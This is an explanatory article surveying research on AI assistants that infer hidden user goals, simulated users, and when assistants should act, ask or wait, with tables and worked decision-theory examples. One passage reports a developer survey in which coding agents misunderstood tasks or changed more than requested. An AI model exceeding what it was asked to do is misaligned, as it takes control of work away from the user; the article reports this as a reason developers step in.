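Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues tried first, easily learns to build a house when it can see the plan, but it learned to build almost nothing when the plan was hidden. They think this happened because it had to learn what the user was building and how to help at once, from a single noisy score. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns the two separately. The table gives averages over 1,000 test houses, where the user was a program that imitates people. An action means placing or breaking a block.

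| Assistant | House finished | User's actions | Built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version after tuning | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself and searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero can search because the rules of the game determine what position follows each move and who has won. An assistant in the Minecraft game can't calculate the next state or the reward in this way, because the next state depends on what the user does and the reward depends on a plan hidden from the assistant. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with four outputs. Two, a suggested action and an estimate of the reward still to come, are carried over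 from AlphaZero. The third predicts the user's next action, and the fourth predicts the plan by giving a probability for each block type at each location.

Before each of its moves in training, the assistant tries out 100 imagined futures. Starting from the history $h$, which contains everything both parties have done so far, it picks the action $a^R$ that maximises

$$Q(h, a^R) + c\,\pi(a^R \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a^R)}$$

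$Q$ is the average result of the imagined futures in which the search has tried that action, $\pi$ is the network's suggestion, $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, and $c$ sets how much it explores. The second term favours promising actions that the search has seldom tried. The assistant then draws a user action from its prediction, works out the resulting state, and estimates the reward by averaging over the plans it considers possible. If the network gives a location an 80 per cent chance of holding stone and a 20 per cent chance of staying empty, placing stone there has an estimated reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The imagined game continues until it reaches a situation new to the search, where the network estimates the remaining reward. The search passes that estimate back to every action along the way. The more often the search tried an action, the more likely the assistant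 is to take it.

To estimate reward in an assistance game, the search scores the user's imagined action using the beliefs the assistant would hold after seeing it, but scores the assistant's own action using the beliefs it holds now. Only the user's action is evidence about the plan, because the assistant chooses its own action without seeing the plan.

After each batch of games, the network learned to suggest the actions the search had preferred and to predict the actual plans and the user's actions more accurately. By the end, the assistant could build 27.3 per cent of the house without the search, acting on the network's suggestions alone. In a separate test, a network with no memory of earlier steps built almost nothing, and the user needed 192 actions rather than 154. The assistant therefore helped only because it used the information in the user's earlier moves, as Woodward and colleagues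 had found on a much smaller grid.

### Making a stand-in for the user

Training the assistant took about 8 million steps, or some 5,500 full-length games. That was too many to play with volunteers, so the assistant practised with a human model, a program that predicts or imitates what a user will do. Laidlaw and colleagues made eight human models. Two learned only to score well at building, one through PPO and the other through AlphaZero. The other six were based on recordings of five people building houses in 18 games. In half of those games, an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the plan. Three of the six models imitated the recordings, one using the games played alone, one using the games with a helper, and one using both. The last three each combined one of these imitators with a search for high-scoring moves, a method known as piKL.

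The researchers compared how well the models predicted what real people did next, measured by cross-entropy (lower is better), and whether the models built at a human pace. The imitation and piKL figures below are for the versions that used all 18 games.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
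| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's actual next action a probability of about 15 per cent. For the PPO model, the probability was about one in 200,000. Programs designed only to score well build much faster than people but predict their actions very poorly. The imitators predict people best but work slowly, probably because each small mistake takes them into a situation the recordings don't cover, where they make another. Adding search makes predictions slightly less accurate and brings the pace close to that of a person.

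Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two score-maximisers did worst. When a piKL model searches ahead, though, it plans as if the other player will do nothing, so it cannot deliberately leave the roof for the assistant to finish, as a person could. It may have picked up some of that behaviour from the games with a human helper, but a simulated user of this kind still can't show how people reorganise their work once they trust the help.

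### Comparing the assistants

Current AI assistants learn mainly by imitation, at least at first, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two that they trained by imitation. The first works like autocomplete. It learned from 10,000 simulated building games with the plan removed, and it acts when it is confident about what the user will do next. The second started from the first, then learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games. All three assistants played with the piKL model that used all 18 recordings.

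| Assistant | House finished | User's actions | Built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Like autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistance-game assistant saved the user 66 actions, or 27 per cent, and built 26 per cent of the house. These percentages are almost equal, so the user placed about one block fewer for each block that the assistant got right. In placing blocks, then, the assistant replaced the user. The house ended up little better, since the improvement from 90.0 to 92.6 per cent is about as large as the margin of error. The assistant did complement the information in the user's moves. Laidlaw and colleagues report no game in which the assistant built alone, so the interaction can't be quantified.

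The second imitator had only nine games of human help to learn from, so its weak result is limited evidence against imitation. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of those games, but the comparison still shows only that practice with a simulated user beats imitation when there are very few examples to imitate. The study with real people suggests that imitating a good helper is not a bad idea in principle.

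In that study, 16 participants each built one house five times. After a practice attempt, they built it once alone and once each with the imitator of a human helper, the assistance-game assistant and an experienced human player. The order varied between participants to even out practice effects, and nobody told them which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, the assistance-game assistant's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the assistance-game assistant than when building alone. A perfect imitator of the human helper would presumably have matched the human's 4.0 and so been rated above the assistance-game assistant.

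Participants were especially impressed by the assistant's ability to learn from corrections, so the gain with people came partly from correcting errors, including the assistant's own, as well as from dividing up the blocks. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the sample was small and the test for saved actions was one-sided. Each participant also saw the plan as a transparent overlay and had already built the house once, so they knew what they wanted more precisely than most users of a code editor do.

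### Sharing a kitchen

In the cooking game Overcooked, players fetch onions, tomatoes and dishes, and earn points for the soups they serve. Both players see the whole kitchen and the soup orders, so they usually both know the goal. The difficulty is staying out of each other's way. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used the game to study agents that learn by self-play, practising with copies of themselves.

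These agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with a program that mimicked human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed for that program. Two copies in effect settle on a routine that only they share, much as Woodward and colleagues' paired networks did. A planning algorithm that took the human model into account also did better, but only when it had an exact model of its partner. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker than with the simulated partner. Carroll and colleagues attribute the improvement to agents adapting to how the person played. This adaptation improved the division of labour, and it depended on information about the partner's habits rather than about a hidden goal.

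Researchers have since tried to prepare agents for a wider range of partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in one kitchen layout. A convention is a shared habit that works only if both players follow it, such as which direction to walk around the kitchen. Only one agent, CoMeDi, scored above 3.25, the average for people paired with an expert human partner. The p-value was 0.045, which is weak evidence given that the study tested four agents.

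Practising with varied partners doesn't help an agent if those partners all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. The agent, which had practised with a pool of other programs, ignored her preference and added onions to the tomatoes, making a soup that nobody had ordered. The score would have been higher if the agent had followed her less efficient plan or done nothing. It failed because it lacked information about her hidden goal.

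### Playing chess with a weaker partner

The strongest action for an expert can be a poor choice if someone weaker has to follow it up. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) with two team versions of chess. In the first, a coin toss before every move decides whether a strong or a weak engine plays it, and the two can't consult. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chooses the move. In most tests, the weak engine was a version of Maia that imitates human players at roughly the 20th percentile on a popular chess website.

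The researchers paired Maia with three strong partners they had designed. Each team played against a team of Maia and Leela, an open-source engine in the style of AlphaZero. One partner, the expector, considers all four possible outcomes of the next two coin tosses, predicts what each player would do, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. The second searches ahead using only Maia's judgement. The third is a version of Leela trained further on team games. All three won more than half the available points in both versions of the game. The expector did best in the coin-toss game, with 66.5 per cent, although it scored only 14 per cent against Leela in ordinary chess. The partner that searched with Maia's judgement won about 60 per cent at hand and brain, but almost never beat Leela one-on-one.

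The expector gave up some strength in its own moves to help its weak partner play better. On average, each of its moves lowered its chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Its weak partner's moves lost 3.37 points each, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner. The 0.84-point improvement in the partner's moves was larger than the 0.21 points the expector gave up on its own.

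So the gain came from changing how many errors the weaker players made. The strong engine already knew its partner's goal, and a coin flip decided which of them moved. But only part of the gain came from fewer errors on the engine's own side. The expector also tricked the opposing Maia into bad moves, and the engine with extra training showed no measurable helping effect on its partner's next move. An assistant in a document or code editor has no opponent to trick, so only the helping carries over.

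The weak partners were all programs, but Hamade and colleagues tested how much the results depend on knowing the partner. They gave the expector a general model of players at the right level and paired it with 23 engines that each imitated a particular person. Its median score fell to 53.3 per cent, and it was significantly ahead with 18 of the 23. Partners with a very different style were harder to play with. Two engines had been trained for team play, one with Maia and one with a weak engine of another kind, and both lost when they swapped partners. Unlike these engines, a person might also learn from a strong partner or stop trying.

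### Leaving the player fewer choices

An assistant can also help the user choose better by removing bad options. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people, who played 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire on a 10 by 10 grid. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile while the fire spreads at random from the others. A burning tile left alone burns for three steps. The player loses a point for each tile that catches fire.

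An AI agent trained on the game gives every burning tile a score between 0 and 1. The system then lets the player choose only among tiles whose scores come close enough to the best:

$$\tilde{q}(a) + W \ge \tilde{q}(a_{\text{best}}) - \varepsilon$$

$\tilde{q}(a)$ is the agent's score for tile $a$, $W$ is a small random bonus, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much freedom the player has. Suppose four tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.5. Without the bonus, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would let the player pick any of the first three. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the player can pick any burning tile, and with $\varepsilon = 0$ the agent in effect decides.

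Players did best with $\varepsilon$ at around 0.1. They then did 29.65 per cent better than unaided players, who could choose any action, and 2.31 per cent better than the AI agent alone. Both differences were statistically significant. The agent alone therefore did about 27 per cent better than unaided players, so replacing the player with the agent would have achieved nearly all the improvement. The further gain of about 2 per cent from keeping the player involved may not justify the player's time. Straitouri and colleagues also picked the best value of $\varepsilon$ from dozens they had tried, which tends to overstate its benefit somewhat.

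Even so, a small gain over a much stronger agent is unusual, and its source is fairly clear. The agent prevented the player's serious mistakes, and the player sometimes chose better than the agent among options that the agent rated nearly equal. Both had the same information about the forest and the goal. Players didn't need to judge when to trust the agent, because they couldn't overrule it. That suits a game with an agreed score, but if the user's goal were hidden from the system, it could fade out the one option the user wanted.

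This result required real players because the right amount of freedom depends on which mistakes people make and how they choose from a short list. A simulated player would only have reproduced its designer's assumptions about both.

### Working on the same document

Office work has no score, and users often don't mention some of their preferences until a draft goes wrong. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, built a shared workspace for three such jobs: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper and analysing a table of data. The person and the agent can both edit the document at any time. The agent can also message the person or wait, and the system notifies it when the document changes or the person sends a message.

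The agents ran on models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Real users preferred the results of the best collaborative agents to those of fully autonomous ones in 86 per cent of comparisons for travel plans, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for related work. This order would make sense if collaboration helps most when the user has information the agent lacks, such as what sort of trip she wants. Users may also have favoured some results because they had helped produce them. However, 65 per cent of the sessions with real users had communication failures, and in 40 per cent the agent lost track of the situation. Several generations of newer models have been released since these rates were measured.

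Tests with a simulated user were less favourable. GPT-4o played the user and received hidden facts about what the user knew or wanted. Some teams ran out of steps before they delivered anything. The table shows results for the simpler of two kinds of collaborative agent, also running on GPT-4o. Shao and colleagues scored quality from 0 to 1 for delivered work only, so the last column multiplies the delivery rate by the average quality score to count undelivered work as zero.

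| Task | Agent | Delivered | Quality if delivered | Quality overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel plan | Autonomous | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.52 |
| | Collaborative | 74.5% | 0.641 | 0.48 |
| Related work | Autonomous | 96.0% | 0.583 | 0.56 |
| | Collaborative | 98.0% | 0.588 | 0.58 |
| Data analysis | Autonomous | 99.1% | 0.408 | 0.40 |
| | Collaborative | 92.7% | 0.311 | 0.29 |

Collaboration improved the travel plans that were delivered, but the collaborative agent failed to deliver so many that the autonomous agent scored higher overall. In data analysis, the collaborative agent delivered less often and its results were worse. Results with GPT-4 Turbo were similar, with collaboration scoring higher on related work, level on travel and lower on data analysis. Consulting a user takes up steps, and it helps only if the user knows something that the agent needs. In these tests, the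 researchers ensured this by giving the simulated user facts that were hidden from the agent. Such tests can show whether an agent asks for these facts and uses them, but not how often real users have them or whether they can put them into words.

### When only the user can reach the device

Sometimes a company's agent has to involve the user. τ²-bench (Barres et al., 2025), a set of simulated customer service tasks, includes telecom problems in which the customer has to carry out some of the steps on her own device. Yang and Shi (2026) report in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the first-try success rate of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, was about 18 percentage points lower under this arrangement than when it controlled every tool itself.

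In a task designed to need both parties, the agent mainly contributes information, and the customer acts and reports what happened. Neither is enough alone, yet the pair does worse than an agent that could do everything. The two complement each other only because the agent can't reach the device, and a company that could safely reach it remotely would have good reason to do so.

Yang and Shi also tested whether it helps to divide the agent's side of the work. They compared a single agent with a team of three built from the same model, one to talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on company policy. The team did worse in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other, although its planner was at a disadvantage because it was never given the tool descriptions. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead of GPT-5.2, the tie became a 10-point win for the team.

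### How well do simulated users stand in for people?

If a conclusion changes with the simulated customer, it may reflect how the simulator behaves. *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes that the program playing the user controls when the agent receives information and sometimes also takes the user's actions. The benchmark scores whether such programs keep to their assigned role, but a program can do that perfectly and still behave unlike any real customer.

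Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared human and simulated customers directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ²-bench's predecessor, τ-bench, in which the customer can only talk. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Most general-purpose models were easier for the agent to deal with than people were. Short messages made up 29 per cent of what people wrote but only 1 per cent of what GPT-4o wrote, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulators also tended to give names, e-mail addresses and order numbers all at once, so the agent had to do less to find out what the customer wanted.

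That matters a great deal for assistants whose supposed advantage is inferring a user's goal, because they have little chance to show it if the simulated user states the goal in her first message. Asking a simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues added their findings to one simulator's instructions, and its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

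The automatic scoring was also an unreliable measure of whether users got what they wanted. τ-bench counts a task as successful if the database ends up exactly as the designers expected. Participants judged 70.6 per cent of the tasks that failed under that rule to be successes, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. They were role-playing from written instructions, so their judgements aren't conclusive either.

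*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. The simulators worked least well as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every simulated result would therefore be wrong for many tasks and users.

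In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether training an assistant with a simulated user makes it better with real people. They trained copies of one small chat assistant with different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on what real people had written to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, people preferred the assistant trained with the first simulator to the original 51 per cent of the time, which was not a detectable difference. They preferred the assistant trained with the second simulator to the original 58 per cent of the time.

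On a benchmark built from real conversations, larger simulators trained on human data produced better assistants, but larger role-playing models didn't. Similarly, in Minecraft, the human models that had learned from recordings of people produced the best assistants. Good simulated users seem to need human data, though data from 18 games was enough to be useful in Minecraft. On the conversation benchmark, Suh and colleagues found that the choice of simulator made the largest difference in creative writing, role-playing and editing, and no significant difference in mathematics or coding. But their assistant could only reply to messages, so the choice may matter more for a coding assistant that edits the same file as its user.

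## When should an assistant act, ask, suggest or wait?

In Shao and colleagues' tests, agents that consulted a simulated user sometimes ran out of steps before delivering anything. An agent that never consults anyone avoids that problem but will sometimes do the wrong work. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) addresses this choice by setting out when a program should act on its guess about what a user wants, when it should ask her, and when it should leave her alone. "Mixed-initiative" means either the user or the program can take the first step.

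### Horvitz's threshold

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, built these ideas into LookOut, a program that worked with Outlook, the company's e-mail and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something because of it. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether she wanted an appointment, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit and save.

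Let $p$ be the probability that the user has a certain goal $G$. If the program acts ($A$), the result is worth $u(A,G)$ when she has the goal and $u(A,\neg G)$ when she doesn't. If it does nothing ($\neg A$), the two values are $u(\neg A,G)$ and $u(\neg A,\neg G)$. Acting has the higher expected value when $p$ is above the threshold

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{\left[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)\right] + \left[u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)\right]}$$

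The numerator is the loss from acting when the user didn't want the assistant to act. The second bracket in the denominator is the loss from failing to act when she did. The threshold depends only on the ratio of these two losses.

Suppose a programmer renames a function in one file, and her assistant has to guess whether she wants the same change in every other file. Making the change saves her ten minutes if she wants it, but she needs twenty minutes to repair the damage if she doesn't. If we count doing nothing as 0, the assistant should make the change only if the probability that she wants it is more than 20/(20 + 10), or two-thirds.

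The threshold for acting depends on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating hard on something else. If the harm rises from 2 to 5, the threshold rises to 5/6. When the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help is worse. If doing nothing when she wanted the change counts as −1 instead of 0, with the harm of an unwanted action still at 2, the threshold drops to 1/2.

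The assistant can also ask. Suppose that a question takes one minute of the programmer's time, a loss of 0.1, and that her answer resolves the uncertainty. The assistant makes the change if she says yes and does nothing if she says no.

| Probability that she wants the change | Do nothing | Act | Ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0 | −1.85 | −0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
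| 0.98 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Asking is best between $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.95$. Below that range, the change is too unlikely to be worth mentioning. Above it, the risk of a mistake is too small to justify the minute. In general, if a right guess gains $g$, a wrong one loses $L$ and a question costs $c$, asking is best when

$$\frac{c}{g} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

The next table keeps the gain at 1 and changes the two costs.

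| Situation | Cost of a wrong action | Cost of a question | Ask when p is between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renaming, as above | 2 | 0.1 | 0.10 and 0.95 |
| The action is irreversible | 20 | 0.1 | 0.10 and 0.995 |
| The question breaks her concentration | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.75 |
| The question badly breaks her concentration | 2 | 1 | never |
| She can undo the action in a minute | 0.1 | 0.1 | never |

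An irreversible action, such as deleting a database table, raises the top of the range in which the assistant should ask, so it should ask even when it is 99 per cent sure. The range narrows from both ends when interruptions take up more of the user's time. In the last row, asking always takes a minute, whereas acting loses a minute only when the guess is wrong, so the assistant should act whenever $p$ is above about 0.09 and let the user correct any mistake.

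All of this assumes that the user can answer well. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026) points out that repeated approval requests burden people, and that handing them a decision is ineffective if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. If a tired user approves everything, her answers give the assistant no information, so it acts as it would have without asking, and the requests only waste her time.

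A smaller step is sometimes better than any of these options. When LookOut couldn't identify the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. A coding assistant could likewise list the other files that contain the old name and let the user decide which to change.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists call the benefit of a question the value of information. It is the expected value of the best choice after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best choice without it. In the renaming example at $p = 0.8$, the expected value is 0.4 if the assistant acts now and 0.8 if it acts only after a yes, so the answer is worth 0.4. At $p = 0.98$ the answer is worth 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 lost by asking.

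The user's answer is most valuable at $p = 2/3$, where acting and doing nothing are equally good and a mistake is easiest to make. The assistant is most uncertain at $p = 1/2$, so the most valuable answer isn't always the one that removes the most uncertainty. An answer has no value if it can't change what the assistant does, even if it reveals a lot about the user.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this to requests in ordinary language. They treat the conversation as an assistance game, with the user's intention as the hidden goal. Their method, REVOIR, needs no extra training and has a language model estimate each quantity in the calculation. On ambiguous questions it works as follows:

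1. The model proposes five things the user might have meant and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities.
2. It drafts an answer and rates how well that answer would serve each possible meaning. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
3. It writes five possible clarifying questions. For each question and each meaning, it simulates the user's reply, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates it.
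4. It subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply. If the best question then has a higher value than answering now, REVOIR asks it.

If the user can correct a wrong answer, the method also simulates her correction and adds its expected benefit to the value of answering now.

The first test used questions with several valid interpretations, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been remade several times. One language model played the user, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. One competing method, REIGN, works like REVOIR but picks questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's meaning. A simpler method keeps asking until its uncertainty falls below a fixed level. A third, ReAct, only has the model reason in words before each step. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and with REVOIR and REIGN set to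 prefer short messages.

| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Score | Questions, if the user can correct it | Corrections | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REIGN | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Fixed uncertainty level | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |

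The interactive methods have similar scores, with ReAct's slightly higher than REVOIR's, but REVOIR asked far fewer questions. It was also the only method in the table that asked less when the user could correct it. This is consistent with the threshold rule, under which an assistant should ask less when mistakes are easy to fix.

With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct asked very little and scored lower than REVOIR. More reasoning time mostly made the model ask even less and didn't consistently improve its answers. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly after some reasoning beat every interactive method, because the model listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring didn't penalise length. An assistant has little reason to ask when one action serves all the likely goals, provided the user doesn't mind a longer answer.

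The second test was ADAPT, Patel and colleagues' set of simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama 3.1 70B and no examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied about 50 per cent of the preferences, roughly matching an agent that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions. With such examples in its instructions, REVOIR reached 58.8 per cent for users it had seen examples of and 56.0 per cent for new ones. A model that Patel and colleagues had trained to ask good questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. The value-of-information calculation therefore reduced the number of questions, while the further gain in satisfied preferences came from the examples of what other people like.

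The evidence has gaps that matter for shared environments. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that the user leaves all physical actions to the assistant, so their method can't yet compare asking a question with letting the user do the step. Every user was simulated. When nine people reviewed some of the conversations, they agreed with the simulated user's verdict on the answer in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so real users may accept more imperfect answers and correct the assistant less often than simulated ones. The ambiguous-question test also had no penalty for a short message, so the method didn't account for the burden of interrupting someone.

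### Suggestions in a code editor

A suggestion is like a question with the work already attached. The user loses a little time checking it, whether or not she accepts it, but the assistant changes nothing without her consent. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, adapted Horvitz's rule to GitHub Copilot as it worked in August 2022, when it offered grey text whenever the programmer paused. They measured value by the time she needs to finish the code. A suggestion is worth showing only if the probability that she will accept it is above

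$$P^* = \frac{\text{time to check it} + \text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code herself} - \text{time to edit the suggestion}}$$

Suppose a programmer spends one second waiting for a suggestion and five checking it. Writing the code herself would take thirty seconds, and tidying up the suggested version would take six. The threshold is then 6/(30 − 6), or 25 per cent. If the tidying takes twenty seconds, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. The assistant should therefore show long suggestions that need heavy repairs only when it is fairly sure of them.

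Mozannar and colleagues couldn't predict well how long programmers would take to check a suggestion, so they estimated only the probability that it would be accepted. Their data covered 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had accepted about 21 per cent of nearly 169,000 suggestions. In sessions kept aside for testing, they found that a filter could have hidden 25 per cent of suggestions, about 95 per cent of which programmers had rejected. By my calculation, it would have removed only about 6 per cent of the accepted suggestions. A stricter filter would have hidden 53 per cent of all suggestions, including about a fifth of the accepted ones. GitHub later added a minimal version of the filter to Copilot.

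Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion depends on what they are doing as well as on the code. In a smaller study by the same group, 21 programmers labelled what they were doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or checking documentation. A model predicted acceptance correctly 84 per cent of the time with these labels and 62 per cent without them. An editor can't usually observe what someone is thinking about, which limits how well any rule of this kind can work.

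Acceptance is also a poor target for training, because people are likely to accept a short, obvious suggestion even when it saves them almost no work. Mozannar and colleagues used their acceptance model to rank partial solutions to 164 programming problems, ranging from the first word to the complete answer. When the programmer had already written a line or more, the highest-ranked version ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems, and after the first word or symbol for at least 40.

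The same caution applies to later results. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a deployed system that adjusts the delay before each suggestion based on developers' reactions, to reduce the number of suggestions they dismiss unread. According to *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), the acceptance rate rose from 4.9 to 18.6 per cent over two months, and wasted calls to the model fell by 75 per cent. Fewer wasted calls are a clear saving, but a system can raise its acceptance rate just by showing fewer suggestions, so we can't conclude from the rate alone that developers finished their work sooner.

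### Help that programmers didn't request

Proactive assistants offer help without waiting for a request. They can suggest the next line of code, a review or a different approach, but they can also interrupt the user's work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. In the renaming example, losing ten minutes counts as a penalty of 1, which is high enough that the assistant should never ask.

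The assistant may still be able to ask later. Suppose that $p$ is 0.6 and that the penalty for interrupting with a question is 0.5 now but only 0.1 once the programmer reaches a natural break, while the delay reduces the benefit of a correct change from 1 to 0.8. Asking now has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, while asking later has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.38. LookOut used a simple version of this idea by waiting longer before offering help with long messages, because users spent more time reading them before turning to their calendars.

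In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of an assistant's offers in real work. For five days, 15 professional developers used an assistant that offered advice on code quality in a JetBrains editor. It made offers when a developer gave the AI a vague instruction, declined an AI edit, or committed changes, which means saving a finished piece of work to the project's history. Developers engaged with 52 per cent of the offers after a commit but dismissed 62 per cent of those after a declined edit. They took an average of 45 seconds to interpret well-timed proactive suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for help they had requested.

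These results favour waiting for a natural break, but timing wasn't the only difference. Declining an edit is also evidence that a developer doesn't want the AI's help with it, so a second offer should have a lower $p$ at any time. The content differed too. The AI offered a review after a commit, and an explanation or an alternative after a declined edit. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* summarises another experiment, by Chen and colleagues in 2025, in which an assistant that responded to the programmer's current state reached 90 per cent preference among 65 participants, compared with 47 per cent for a more persistent version. Neither preference nor engagement measures how much work people complete. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) may lead to better tests, as it introduces the first benchmark for proactive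 coding help built from developers' recorded activity in their editors rather than from simulations.

Unrequested help doesn't necessarily make people feel less in control. In a problem-solving task, *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compared help that people requested by pressing a button with help that arrived on a timer. Both groups reported similar levels of control, probably because the timer group could set the interval and the number of steps the AI took. In a study of writers, *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) found that unrequested suggestions didn't reduce people's sense of ownership, contrary to its hypothesis. One possible explanation in the paper is that people find a suggestion easier to reject when they haven't made an effort to ask for it.

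Writers in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) judged timing by whether a suggestion matched what they were trying to do at that moment. They found it unobtrusive when suggestions appeared at the side of the screen and faded if ignored. Under the rule, an assistant can guess more often with such a display because a wrong guess does less harm. The writers were more hesitant to let the AI carry out a suggestion that was meant to make them think.

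With coding agents, the user often interrupts the assistant. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 per cent of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 per cent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent), or had changed more than requested (51 per cent). Developers wanted agents to check in at the kinds of points where they had seen agents go wrong. This fits the rule, because a pause is most useful where the agent is often wrong and mistakes take long to repair.

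### Should the AI decide when to involve the user?

With most of these tools, a person leads the work and decides when to use AI. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, argue that this default fits current AI capabilities less and less. People have limited attention and memory, and coordinating a large task uses up both. Tang and colleagues propose that the AI should plan and track the work, and call on the person as it would call on a search engine or a calculator. It would call on her when she is better at a step, has information it lacks, or needs to authorize a decision.

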